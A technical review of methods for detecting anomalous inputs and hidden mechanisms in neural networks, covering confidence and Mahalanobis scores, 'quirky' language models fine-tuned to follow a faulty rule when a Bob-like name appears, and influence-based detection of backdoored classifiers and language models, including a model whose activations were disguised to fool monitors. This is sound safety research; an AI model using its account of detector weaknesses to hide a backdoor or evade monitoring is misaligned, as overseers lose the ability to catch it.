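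These are some of their results for classifiers built on a vision Transformer, with AURC multiplied by 1,000. The largest logit is closely related to energy, since the largest term dominates the sum of exponentials. Their comparison did not include energy itself or nearest-neighbor distance.

| Classifier trained on | Test inputs | Plain confidence | Largest logit | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
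| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary test images | 14.2 | 23.5 | 21.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | Corrupted images | 69.0 | 79.0 | 83.4 |
| CIFAR-100, in broad classes | New subtypes of the known classes | 70.0 | 86.1 | 158 |
| Wildlife camera photos | Ordinary test images | 86.1 | 111 | 188 |
| CIFAR-100 | New classes, from CIFAR-10 | 238 | 226 | 219 |
| House numbers | Digits left out of training | 147 | 146 | 124 |

Mahalanobis distance beats plain confidence only in the last two rows, where the foreign images belong to classes that the classifier doesn't have. Every answer on such an image is wrong, so detecting a foreign image also detects an error. In the other rows some answers are right and some are wrong, and plain confidence separates them better. The gap is largest for new subtypes, such as a breed of dog that wasn't in the training data, where Mahalanobis distance does more than twice as badly. No method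 in the study, including several designed specifically to detect errors, beat plain confidence over the full range of conditions.

Some earlier papers may have underestimated how well plain confidence detects errors. Jaeger and colleagues noticed that computers often round a probability very close to 1 to exactly 1, which makes many predictions tie. On CIFAR-10, this happened to 82 percent of the Transformer's predictions at the standard 32-bit precision. Switching to 64 bits raised the AUROC of plain confidence for detecting errors from 0.86 to 0.95.

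### The wrong question

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) makes a more fundamental objection. It argues that a distance between activations measures whether an input produces unusual activations, and a logit score measures whether the classifier is unsure which class to pick. On this view, neither shows whether the input came from a different distribution, and training a classifier doesn't require it to learn the features that would.

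In their simplest example, a classifier trained on airplanes, cats and trucks is given pictures of dogs. The dogs' activations overlap almost entirely with the cats', and Mahalanobis distance separates dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. For larger models, they trained a second classifier on the activations of both familiar and unfamiliar images, which a real tester couldn't do, and took its error as the lowest that any score based on those activations could achieve. This minimum was above 5 percent on the hardest dataset, even for a very large model pretrained on internet-scale data.

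Part of the remaining error is due to directions that don't matter for the comparison. When Li and colleagues computed Mahalanobis distance only in the directions that best separated familiar images from a particular foreign dataset, AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best directions for one foreign dataset made the score worse on others, so a tester can't choose them without knowing which foreign data the classifier will receive. A more accurate description of the trusted activations doesn't necessarily help either. On one ImageNet classifier, Li and colleagues gradually replaced the fitted covariances with an equal spread in every direction, and detection steadily improved even though the model of the trusted data got worse. On a smaller classifier, however, Lee and colleagues found in 2018 that Mahalanobis distance beat plain distance.

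Logit scores did badly too. On average across 14 ImageNet models, plain confidence, the largest logit, energy and entropy each accepted more than 60 percent of out-of-distribution images at a threshold that accepted 95 percent of in-distribution ones. In-distribution images that show several objects have high uncertainty because more than one label fits.

The classifier may run a dog through the same steps as a cat. If so, the small distance correctly indicates the same mechanism, and the answer is wrong because that mechanism doesn't suit the input, as with the two-number network on negative numbers. This is only one possible reading of these experiments, because nobody checked the mechanism.

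Some reported failures of out-of-distribution scores may not be failures if the scores are judged by whether they predict a classifier's errors. Li and colleagues took a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and tested whether logit scores could distinguish its training data from another dataset, SNLI. The scores classified more than 95 percent of SNLI's sentence pairs as familiar. But SNLI poses the same task, so whether this is a problem depends on how many of those pairs the model got right.

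*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) refined this ranking without overturning it. It compared 22 scores under a protocol based on that of Jaeger and colleagues, and added energy, normalized Mahalanobis distance and a nearest-neighbor score. For errors on ordinary test images, simple scores computed from the output probabilities were again the best. On foreign images, the best scores depended on the network and on how far the images were from the training data. For example, energy did well on mildly foreign images in the smaller networks, while scores that measure what a compressed reconstruction of the activation leaves out did well in Transformers. Normalized Mahalanobis distance beat the standard version in 93 percent of comparisons on the smaller networks, but was rarely among the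 best scores there. On ImageNet models, it was the best score more often than any other, in 34 percent of comparisons.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tried to predict which score would work best for a classifier from how tightly its activations cluster by class, without using any out-of-distribution images. Their method, fitted on one small network design, worked well on a similar one. On 47 ImageNet models, however, the shortlist of scores it picked did about as well as a random shortlist of the same size.

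### Surprise adequacy

Software testers developed similar measures for a different problem, choosing which test inputs are worth running. *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing Using Surprise Adequacy* (Kim, Feldt and Yoo, 2019) proposed two measures of how surprising an input is relative to the training data, on the assumption that good test sets should range from familiar inputs to very surprising ones. Likelihood-based surprise increases as the estimated density of training activations around the new activation falls. Distance-based surprise takes the nearest training activation of the class the network predicts, and divides its distance from the new activation by its distance from the nearest training activation of any other class.

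For example, suppose cats have activations at 1 and 2 on a line, and dogs at 8. If the network calls a new input with activation 5 a cat, the nearest cat is 3 away, at 2, and that cat is 6 away from the nearest dog. The surprise is 3/6 = 0.5. Dividing by the distance to the other class makes the same shift count for more where the classes are close together, which is useful because a small shift there can change the answer.

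Replications have been mixed. Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella (2021), in *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy*, reproduced part of the original results on handwritten digits but found that the scores can change a lot between networks that differ only in the randomness of training. Weiss and Tonella (2022), in *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization and Active Learning*, trained 32,200 models and compared ways of ordering test inputs so that the misclassified ones come first. They confirmed an earlier finding that a simple score computed from the softmax probabilities outperforms surprise measures, and found that plain confidence did as well as that score. Testers have therefore had little reason so far to use anything beyond a classifier's output to find its errors.

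### Rejecting unusual requests to a language model

Plain confidence isn't available in the same form for a language model that writes long answers, but activation distance still is. Bai and colleagues (2022) used it to turn away strange or harmful requests in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic. They used ordinary requests for help as the reference set, so the filter needs no examples of harmful requests. The score is a Mahalanobis-type distance, with a covariance matrix estimated from data. It worked best on activations from around the middle of the network, whereas distance scores for image classifiers usually use the last hidden layer.

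The test measured whether the score separated harmful requests from helpful ones, so it again tested for unusual inputs, not errors or mechanisms. Such a filter may reject a harmless but odd request and accept a harmful one in everyday wording. Researchers have since applied the same distances to language models they deliberately trained to answer in two ways, so that they know which mechanism is in use. They have also built other detectors on sparse features instead of raw activations.

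## Activation distance in language models trained to answer in two ways

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Alex Mallen and colleagues at the research group EleutherAI fine-tuned language models, meaning they trained them further on a small new dataset. The resulting "quirky" models answer correctly when the name Alice appears in the prompt and follow a faulty rule when the name Bob appears.

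In one dataset, the model judges whether sums are true or false. Bob's rule adds one to the first digit of the correct answer, so for 3 + 29 a model prompted with Bob accepts 42 and rejects 32. Another dataset asks whether a city lies in the Northern hemisphere, and under Bob's rule the answer is yes if the city lies east of Greenwich. The answer for Tokyo is yes under both rules, but for New York the correct answer is yes and Bob's is no. In a dataset of product reviews, Bob's rule depends on whether the review contains any of 2,000 positive words. An expanded version of the study has twelve datasets of this kind. The faulty rules are consistent and often give the right answer.

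### The first result

Mallen and colleagues fitted their detector only on easy questions with Alice in the prompt. In each layer, they trained a probe on these questions to tell true statements from false ones. They represented each input as a list of probe outputs, one per layer, and scored a new input by the Mahalanobis distance of its list from those of the easy Alice questions. They tested whether this score could tell hard questions with Bob from hard questions with Alice. In the addition dataset, a question was easy if the shorter number had at most two digits and hard if it had at least four.

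The AUROC was above 0.99 on addition. Over eleven datasets it averaged between 0.90 and 0.95, depending on the kind of probe. It was lowest on three datasets (capital cities, science questions and book authors) where fine-tuning had not made the models behave very differently for the two names.

On hard questions with Bob, the probes could often still extract the correct answer from the middle layers, although the output followed the faulty rule. This suggests that the model works out the correct answer for both names and departs from it in later layers. EleutherAI later found a connection between the last two layers of one quirky model that seemed to play a large part in the switch between correct and faulty answers on several datasets. If the models do work this way, much of the computation is the same for both names, and a detector has to pick up a fairly small difference.

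### Sixteen names on each side

Every normal prompt in this design contained the name Alice, and every anomalous one contained Bob. A detector could therefore get a perfect score by detecting that Alice was missing, even if it measured nothing about how the model reached its answer.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, made this task harder by using 16 Alice-like names and 16 Bob-like names. They fine-tuned two open models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, on all the names and on questions of every difficulty. The detectors' trusted set contained only the easiest quarter of the questions, with the first four Alice-like names. The test set contained the hardest quarter, with the last twelve names of each type. Every test input therefore had a name and a level of difficulty that were absent from the trusted set, and the detector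 had to flag only the inputs with Bob-like names.

For Mahalanobis distance on Mistral's activations, the extra names did not improve detection on any dataset except modular addition, and on many datasets they made it much worse. The original method, which used probe outputs, also did worse. This surprised EleutherAI, since a probe for whether a statement is true should not depend on the name in the prompt.

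### What the detectors compared

Johnston and colleagues tried detectors in two settings. In the online setting, the detector uses only the trusted set and scores each new input separately, as a tester would have to when an anomaly first appears. In the offline setting, it also uses the whole batch of test inputs, without labels showing which are anomalous. The best offline score, called quantum entropy, first rescales the activations so that the trusted ones vary equally in every direction. It then gives extra weight to the direction in which the test inputs vary most. This helps when many test inputs share one unusual mechanism, because their activations may all shift the same way. The method suits quirky models well because Bob always goes wrong in the same way.

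Besides raw activations, the researchers used features that estimate causal effects. Ablating every part of a large model on every input is slow, so they used attribution patching, which estimates the effect of an ablation as the change in a part's output multiplied by the slope of the final answer with respect to that output. In the two-number network, replacing the first unit's output on (7, 3) with its average changes it from 4 to 2. The slope is 1, so the estimate is −2, which matches the actual drop from 7 to 5. For each attention head (a component that moves information between tokens), the researchers estimated the effect on the difference between the logits for "Yes" and "No", always using those two logits, and treated the estimates for a layer as a vector. A variant, probe shift, estimates how much the same ablations change the output of a probe that predicts the model's answer.

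For Llama, they also tried the sparse features of an autoencoder and the output of a normalizing flow, a learned reversible function that turns activations into a simple, known distribution. Two other methods did not compare inputs with the trusted set. One was a probe trained to tell common misconceptions from correct statements, and the other measured how far the answer moved when a rephrased prompt suggested that the answer was no.

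They scored most of these features by Mahalanobis distance or by the local outlier factor, a measure from 2000 that compares how crowded the trusted set is around a new point with how crowded it is around the point's neighbors, meaning its k nearest trusted points. The density at a point is 1 divided by its average distance to its neighbors. If a neighbor is closer to the point than to its own k-th nearest trusted point, the average uses the larger of those two distances. The local outlier factor is the average density of the new point's neighbors divided by the density at the new point. A value near 1 is normal, and larger values indicate outliers.

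For example, suppose the trusted activations lie on a line, four close together at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and four spread out at 10, 12, 14 and 16. With k = 2, a new activation at 1 has a local outlier factor of 5, and one at 18 has a factor of 1.3. The activation at 18 is farther from its nearest trusted neighbor (2 against 0.7), but its factor is lower because the trusted activations near it are also far apart.

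### Average scores

Johnston and colleagues report these AUROCs, averaged over datasets. All are online except the last three rows.

| Features | Score | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | Mahalanobis | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Activations | Local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Attribution | Mahalanobis | 0.827 | 0.639 |
| Attribution | Local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |
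| Probe shift | Mahalanobis | 0.846 | 0.652 |
| Probe shift | Local outlier factor | 0.852 | 0.737 |
| Sparse features | Number never active on trusted inputs | not reported | 0.737 |
| Normalizing flow | Mahalanobis | not reported | 0.737 |
| Normalizing flow | Density under the flow | not reported | 0.581 |
| Misconception probe | Probe output | 0.642 | not reported |
| Rephrased prompts | Shift in answer | 0.506 | not reported |
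| Activations (offline) | Quantum entropy | 0.936 | 0.791 |
| Activations (offline) | Likelihood ratio | 0.828 | not reported |
| Activations (offline) | Gaussian mixture | 0.778 | not reported |

Small differences in this table mean little. For Mahalanobis distance on Mistral's activations, an earlier research update from EleutherAI gives 0.871 instead of 0.816. That 0.055 difference is larger than the gap between the best and worst of the activation, attribution and probe-shift detectors on Mistral.

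The averages also combine very different results. On Llama, Mahalanobis distance on activations was almost perfect on all five arithmetic datasets, scoring at least 0.96, and no better than guessing on the other five, scoring between 0.37 and 0.54. Three of those five failures are only partly due to the detector, because Llama had not learned to treat the two kinds of name differently on those datasets. Leaving those three out raises the average from 0.74 to 0.86. The other two, city populations (0.49) and product reviews (0.54), are real failures of the detector, since Llama did learn the faulty rule on both. No detector worked across all models and tasks.

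The lowest score, 0.37 for Llama on science questions, is worse than guessing. Over 99 percent of the correct answers were "true" for the easy questions in the trusted set and "false" for the hard test questions. A correct answer to a hard question therefore looked unfamiliar, and where the faulty rule gave "true" instead, that answer probably looked more like the trusted set. Results on Mistral fit this explanation. One probe-shift detector had an AUROC of 0.55 on science questions where the two rules agree and 0.12 where they disagree, so it consistently ranked the faulty answers as more normal.

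### Different scores, nearly the same results

Johnston and colleagues compared the detectors' AUROCs across datasets and layers. The AUROCs of Mahalanobis distance on activations correlated at 0.97 with those of the local outlier factor on activations and at 0.99 with those of a count of newly active sparse features, but at only 0.60 with those of the local outlier factor on attributions. The researchers concluded that most detectors based on activations draw the same distinctions.

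These correlations do not quite establish that. Each data point is a detector's AUROC on one dataset and layer, so a high correlation shows that two detectors do well or badly on the same datasets and layers, but not that they flag the same inputs. Both could have an AUROC of 0.8 on a dataset and make their mistakes on different questions. Settling this would require comparing their scores input by input.

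Still, there is a plausible reason why the scores should agree. In a second update, EleutherAI computed, for each layer, the squared distance between the average activation for Alice-like names and the average for Bob-like names, and divided it by the total variance of the activations. This ratio predicted the Mahalanobis detector's performance very well. In the later paper, no detector did well when the ratio was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. If the two groups are equally large, a ratio of 0.1 means that the difference between them accounts for only 2.5 percent of the variance. So a detector needs only a little separation between the groups, but when there is almost none, changing the detector's formula doesn't help. For example, the normalizing flow should change the distribution of the activations considerably, yet Mahalanobis distance gave almost the same result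 on each dataset after the flow as before it.

A tester can't compute this number in advance, because it requires knowing which inputs are anomalous. EleutherAI looked for a substitute that doesn't need this information and found only a weak one, the variance of the output logits, which explains about a fifth of the variation in separation (R² = 0.21). So a tester who finds nothing unusual can't easily tell whether the model has no second mechanism or has one that the activations don't separate.

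### Attribution patching compared with activations

Attribution scores had a lower correlation with the activation scores, which suggests that attribution was the measure most likely to add information. On Mistral it did so on one dataset, where the model judges whether one sentence implies or contradicts another and Bob's rule looks for words such as "not" and "never". There, EleutherAI measured an AUROC of 0.57 for Mahalanobis distance on activations and 0.91 for the same distance on attributions. For Llama on product reviews, probe shift with the local outlier factor reached 0.74, compared with 0.54 for Mahalanobis distance on activations. Johnston and colleagues noticed a general pattern in which attribution did modestly better than chance at layers where activations did no better than chance, while the reverse was much less common.

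On most other datasets activations did better, and combining the two kinds of feature didn't help. In EleutherAI's tests on Mistral, joining the features gave an average of 0.850 and averaging the two scores gave 0.843, compared with 0.871 for activations alone. A tester without examples of the anomaly has no obvious way to choose the better kind of feature for a given task.

The results on Llama were weaker still. EleutherAI had kept this model aside to check whether the methods developed on Mistral would carry over. They did on the arithmetic datasets, but every method did poorly on the others. Part of the reason is that Llama was less quirky than Mistral, giving less confident answers and leaning more toward the correct answer with Bob-like names. But it still behaved differently for the two kinds of name on most datasets. EleutherAI took this as a sign that a model can develop practically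 important anomalous behavior that these methods don't reliably detect, and gave the work lower priority. Johnston and colleagues wondered whether anomalies are harder to detect in more capable models. Bai and colleagues found the opposite trend, with strange requests easier to detect in larger models, but a comparison of two models is too small to show whether capability makes detection harder.

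### The rule or the name

Using sixteen names on each side prevents a detector from relying on the one word "Alice", but it could still respond to which group a name belongs to. During fine-tuning the model learned to sort all 32 names into two groups, because it needs the group to choose a rule. Its activations may therefore encode the group even when the answer doesn't depend on it. A detector that picks up the group would score well without showing anything about how the model answers the question.

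Questions on which both rules give the same answer provide a partial check. The table gives EleutherAI's AUROCs for Mistral on these questions and on those where the rules give different answers. The activation columns use Mahalanobis distance, and the attribution columns use the local outlier factor.

| Dataset | Activations, same answer | Activations, different answers | Attribution, same answer | Attribution, different answers |
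|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Modular addition | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| City populations | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| Hemisphere | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Sentence pairs | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Product reviews | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.32 |
| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.38 |

The activation detector does equally well whether or not the two rules conflict, except on science questions. Two explanations fit the equal scores. The detector may be responding to the faulty rule, which the model uses even when that rule gives the right answer. That would be a success, because Christiano wanted a detector to flag a normal-looking output that the model produced for an abnormal reason. Or the detector may be responding to the kind of name, which is also present in both cases.

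Johnston and colleagues report that on modular addition (adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 113), Mistral began to overfit before it had learned to answer differently for the two kinds of name. They say they left such cases out of their results, but the dataset still appears in their appendix, and the activation detector separates the two kinds of name on it almost perfectly. Since there was little or no difference in behavior to detect, the detector was most likely responding to the names. If so, its flags on this dataset are false mismatches, and its near-perfect scores on the other arithmetic datasets are weaker evidence than they look. The case isn't conclusive, because Mistral may have begun to process the two kinds of name differently without this showing much in its answers. A more direct test would be to get the model to apply the faulty rule without any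 name in the prompt.

Attribution scores, by contrast, are higher on most datasets when the rules disagree, which makes sense for a measure of what moves the answer toward "Yes" or "No". But they also reach about 0.9 on modular addition, so they too seem to depend partly on the names.

Even if a detector did find the faulty rule, it would have passed only an easy version of the test. Johnston and colleagues note that their tasks and triggers are simple and artificial. Mallen and colleagues point out a harder case, in which the model always uses a mechanism that doesn't track the truth but gives wrong answers only on questions that people can't check. The model would then use the bad mechanism on the trusted set too, so a new input that used it would look normal.

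Activations and attributions both describe what happens inside the network during a single run. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* instead checks whether the model's behavior on two inputs depends on the same weights.

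## Influence between inputs as a measure of shared mechanism

Two inputs can produce similar activations even when the model's answers to them depend on different weights. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Hugo Lyons Keenan, Christopher Leckie and Sarah Erfani) therefore compares inputs through the weights. The method perturbs the weights slightly, a thousand times or more, and each time records the model's loss on every input, which measures how badly the model predicts a given answer. If the perturbations that raise the loss on one input also tend to raise it on another, the two answers probably rely on the same weights. If a new input's loss record doesn't resemble that of any trusted input, the model may be handling it by a different mechanism.

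### From influence functions to loss records

The method adapts influence functions, a statistical tool from the 1970s that estimates how a model would change if one training example counted for slightly more. The influence of an example z on a quantity φ is

IF(z, φ) = −∇φ(w\*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z; w\*).

Here w\* denotes the trained weights and ℓ(z; w) the loss on z. The quantity φ is usually the loss on some other input. The gradient ∇ lists the slope with respect to each weight, and the Hessian H is a table of how fast the slopes of the total training loss change as the weights move.

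For example, suppose a model has a single weight w, which is also its prediction, and trains on the values 1 and 3 with the loss ½(w − value)². The total loss is lowest at w = 2, where its curvature is 2. At that point, the slope of the loss is 1 for the training value 1 and 2 for a new value of 0. The influence of the training value 1 on the new value is therefore −2 × ½ × 1 = −1. Counting the value 1 more heavily lowers the loss on 0 because it moves the prediction from 2 toward 0.

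Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, scaled this formula up to language models with 52 billion weights by approximating H⁻¹. Strictly speaking, the inverse doesn't exist for a neural network, because many changes to the weights leave the loss as it is. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, avoid the inverse by sampling many weight settings near w\*:

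BIF(z, φ) = −Cov[ℓ(z; w), φ(w)], with w drawn from p(w) ∝ exp(−βL(w)) · exp(−(γ/2)‖w − w\*‖²).

The first factor of p favors weights with a low total loss L, and the second favors weights near the trained weights w\*. To draw samples, the experimenter starts at w\* and repeatedly moves the weights a little down the slope of the loss, a little back toward w\* and a little at random.

Here are made-up loss records for one trusted input and two new ones, over five weight settings.

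| Input | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| New input A | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| New input B | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The trusted record has a mean of 0.3, so its deviations from the mean are −0.2, 0, −0.1, 0.2 and 0.1. A has a mean of 0.5, and its deviations are −0.3, 0, −0.2, 0.4 and 0.1. The products of the paired deviations add up to 0.17, and the squared deviations add up to 0.10 for the trusted record and 0.30 for A. The correlation is 0.17/√(0.10 × 0.30), or about 0.98. For B, the products add up to zero, so the correlation is zero. On this evidence, A depends on the same weights as the trusted input and B doesn't.

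### Scoring a new input

The detection score of a new input x is its average correlation with the trusted inputs:

Det(x) = average over trusted z of Corr[ℓ(z; w), ℓ(x, ŷ; w)].

A low score marks x as anomalous. Here ŷ is the model's own answer to x at its trained weights. The score uses this answer partly because a tester has no correct label for a new input, but mainly because the tester wants to know what produced the model's answer. Suppose a hidden trigger makes a classifier call a picture of a ship an airplane. The loss on "airplane" rises when a perturbation disturbs whatever produced that answer, while the loss on "ship" would track an answer the model did not give.

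Lyons Keenan and colleagues also tried two refinements for image classifiers. The first averages the correlations within each class of trusted images and keeps the highest average, since a normal truck image needs to resemble only the trusted truck images. The second replaces correlation with the concordance coefficient, which is twice the covariance divided by the sum of the two variances and the squared difference between the means. For A it is 0.068/(0.02 + 0.06 + 0.04), or 0.57, because A's loss is higher and varies more than the trusted input's. This sensitivity to the loss's mean and variance is useful because the loss on backdoored inputs tends to rise more under perturbation.

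### The argument from curvature

Why should a hidden mechanism give uncorrelated losses? For small perturbations, the covariance of the losses on z and z′ is approximately

∇ℓ(z)ᵀ Σ ∇ℓ(z′), with Σ = (βH + γI)⁻¹,

where H is now the curvature of the loss on trusted data and I is the identity matrix. In some directions in weight space, called sharp, a small step raises this loss a lot. In flat directions it hardly changes. A backdoor that relied on sharp directions would damage ordinary accuracy, so ordinary testing would probably expose it. A backdoor that survives testing must therefore sit mostly in flat directions, while normal answers depend mostly on sharp ones. If the separation is complete, the covariance is exactly zero.

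Even a slightly incomplete separation can produce a high correlation. Take one sharp direction with curvature 99 and one flat direction with curvature 0, and set β and γ to 1. The sampled weights then spread ten times as far in the flat direction. A trusted input with gradient (1, 0) and a triggered one with gradient (0, 1) have a correlation of 0. If the trusted gradient is (1, 0.1) instead, the correlation rises to 0.71. The argument can still hold if there are many flat directions in which the gradients agree in sign about as often as they disagree, so that the contributions cancel.

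Lyons Keenan and colleagues checked this on a network of about 12,500 weights that reads handwritten digits. For normal images, 90 percent of the squared gradient lay in the 208 sharpest directions, while for backdoored images it took 1,605. Gradients for trusted images mostly agreed in sign with those for normal images and agreed less with those for backdoored ones. This difference in sign seems to explain much of why trusted images correlated more with normal images than with backdoored ones. If all the gradients had agreed in sign, the measured spread across directions would have made the correlation with normal images only about 7 percent higher.

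The argument assumes that the Hessian is invertible. The paper acknowledges that this is false for real networks, so the mathematics serves only as geometric intuition. The argument also assumes that the hidden mechanism contributes nothing to normal performance. That fits a backdoor, but a shortcut that the model also uses on trusted inputs would lie in sharp directions and look normal.

Flat directions also have legitimate uses. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, estimated curvature over about 20 million tokens of text and removed the flattest components from some of a language model's weight matrices. The model then recited much less memorized text. It also got worse at arithmetic and at recalling facts, but it could still reason logically and find facts in a given passage. So if a trusted set contains no sums,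 an ordinary sum might get a low score, which would be a false mismatch. Nobody has tested this with the influence score.

### Backdoored classifiers and language models

The main test used BackdoorBench, a public collection of backdoored image classifiers. A trigger, such as a faint pattern blended into the picture, makes these classifiers output a class the attacker chose. The benchmark rates a defense by its Defense Effectiveness Rating (DER), which is (1 + drop in attack success rate − drop in normal accuracy)/2. Doing nothing scores 0.5, while a defense that cuts attack success from 98 to 3 percent and accuracy from 93 to 90 percent scores (1 + 0.95 − 0.03)/2 = 0.96.

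Across seven attacks and four datasets, with triggers in 5 percent of the training images, the influence score with both refinements averaged 0.93, and the best of seven earlier defenses averaged 0.83. The plain average correlation reached 0.89, so the lead doesn't depend on choosing the best variant. The lead does depend somewhat on the threshold, because the researchers chose the threshold with the highest DER for each detector, which a tester without known anomalies couldn't do. When only 0.1 percent of the training images carried a trigger, the best influence score averaged 0.63 and the best earlier defense 0.59.

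These classifiers come close to Christiano's problem because they label both a real airplane and a triggered ship as an airplane, but for different reasons. In a map of the correlations for one classifier, normal and triggered images formed separate groups even within the same class.

The researchers fine-tuned two language models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, to answer with a fixed hostile sentence whenever a trigger appeared. The simple trigger was a tag in the prompt, and the complex one was a user biography describing a software engineer. The table compares the method's AUROCs with those of Mahalanobis distance and the best of four activation-based detectors.

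| Model and trigger | Mahalanobis | Best activation-based detector | Influence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, simple, after 1,024 training examples | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| Gemma, simple, after 4,096 | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Llama, simple, after 1,024 | 0.790 | 0.825 | 0.987 |
| Llama, simple, after 4,096 | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Gemma, complex | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Gemma, disguised activations | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

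Activation-based detectors can fail when someone has made a model's activations look normal, as the last row shows. The influence score doesn't use activations, but no experiment tested it on a model with disguised loss records.

These results are excellent, but the test was lenient. Every triggered answer was the same hostile sentence, while the trusted answers were ordinary helpful text. The loss on a short fixed sentence could respond distinctively to perturbations regardless of the mechanism that produced the sentence, and a tester could spot such an answer by reading it. A harder test would compare cases where the model gives the same answer for two different reasons.

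The score is also slow to compute. It took about 12 seconds per input on Gemma and 26 on Llama, while the activation-based detectors took roughly a tenth of a second on Gemma. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest running a fast activation monitor first and computing the influence score only for the inputs it flags.

The evidence beyond backdoors is weaker. On adversarial images, which someone has altered slightly to cause a wrong answer, AUROC ranged from 0.88 to 0.98 over four attacks. On the quirky addition model, it was 1.0 with only Alice's statements in the trusted set. Both results come from an offline variant that needs all the test inputs at once. The addition test also had only one name on each side and no change in difficulty, and activation distance already does almost perfectly on addition. The version that scores inputs one at a time was tested on a CIFAR-10 classifier with images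 from other datasets. It reached 0.865 on the harder images and 0.904 on the easier ones, slightly below the 0.880 and 0.907 for plain confidence.

### Does influence measure sameness of mechanism?

Lyons Keenan and colleagues write that influence functions provide "exactly" a measure of whether two inputs engage the same mechanisms. In support, they cite *The Loss Kernel*, in which Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025) trained a two-layer transformer on addition and division modulo 97 and computed the correlations between the losses on 10,000 inputs. The inputs fell into two clearly separate clusters, one for each operation, and the covariances between addition and division inputs were close to zero.

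Adam and colleagues say only that this result is consistent with the theory. They prove that if two tasks use entirely separate sets of weights, the covariance between their losses is zero. But zero covariance doesn't imply separate weights, and they say they don't understand the network well enough to establish that its two mechanisms are separate. Addition and division also had separate vocabularies, so the model processed the numbers in the two tasks through different weights from the first layer on. The clusters could partly reflect this difference in vocabulary, much as a detector for quirky models could respond to the names.

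Losses can also be correlated without any shared mechanism. Adam and colleagues found that inputs with the same label often have correlated losses because noise in the last layer's weights raises or lowers the score of that label for all of them. They could recover the labels perfectly from ten sampling steps on an untrained network, which has learned no mechanism for the inputs to share. This effect probably makes a backdoored image look more normal, because it shares its predicted class with some trusted images, but the influence score still detected most backdoors.

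The results also depend on the sampling settings. On an image classifier, the closest matches were images of similar color when γ was small and images of the same category of object when γ was large. Kreer and colleagues describe γ and β as part of the definition of what the method measures, and say there is no rigorous way to choose them. The choice matters less for backdoor detection, which stayed strong over a wide range of settings.

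Even with ideal sampling, shared dependence on weights is a matter of degree. In the two-number network from the beginning, suppose we perturb only the two weights that feed the output, independently and by similar amounts. The output for (7, 3) changes by four times the first perturbation plus three times the second, and the output for (2, 5) changes by five times the second. The correlation between these changes is 15/(5 × 5) = 0.6. Both inputs use the second unit and only (7, 3) uses the first, but the correlation doesn't determine whether that counts as one mechanism or two. The input (−5, −3), on which the network fails, switches off both units, so its output never changes and its correlation with any other output is undefined.

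Influence functions were built to predict what happens when the training data change, and most tests of them check those predictions. Kreer and colleagues retrained small image classifiers on random subsets of the data and found that their method predicted the resulting losses about as well as the best existing one. It did worse on a small language model, which they attribute to the difficulty of sampling. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that classical influence functions perform poorly in most settings. One reason they give is that a model's weights can change without its behavior changing. If so, two inputs can depend on different weights without any difference that a tester would care about. Grosse and colleagues found that influence falls to almost nothing when a text has the same key phrases in the opposite order. Influence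 might be failing to detect a shared mechanism in this case, or the model might handle the two orders differently.

### Planted behaviors and natural ones

Nearly all the evidence for the influence score comes from behaviors that researchers planted. Planting guarantees that a second mechanism exists. It also makes failures informative, because a detector that misses a crude backdoor is unlikely to find something subtler. Successes are harder to interpret, because planted behaviors may be unusually easy to detect.

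*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) gives a reason to suspect this. It covers 33 models fine-tuned on narrow topics, such as false facts about baking. The difference in activations before and after fine-tuning revealed the topic, even on the first few tokens of unrelated web text. An AI agent that could see these differences was more than 30 times better at identifying the details of the training than one that could only talk to the models. Mixing ordinary text into the training data removed most of the trace. The problem may therefore be smaller for the backdoored language models above, whose training included at least as many ordinary requests as triggered ones. Nobody has checked whether the traces affect loss records.

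A natural mechanism may also be active on the trusted inputs, the harder case that Mallen and colleagues raised. One experiment suggests that this makes detection less accurate. When 5 percent of the trusted images for a backdoored classifier carried the same trigger as the test images, the AUROC of the class-based score fell from 0.997 to 0.878. Trusted images with a different trigger made no difference.

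Memorization is perhaps the closest this work has come to a natural case. Adam and colleagues trained an image classifier on normal pictures mixed with 1,000 wrongly labeled ones, which it could learn only by memorizing them. They added no trigger or separate training stage. The mislabeled pictures formed their own cluster. The variance of the loss under perturbation was about twice as large for them on average, and it separated them from the rest with an AUROC of 0.96.

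## Overlap of sparse autoencoder features between inputs

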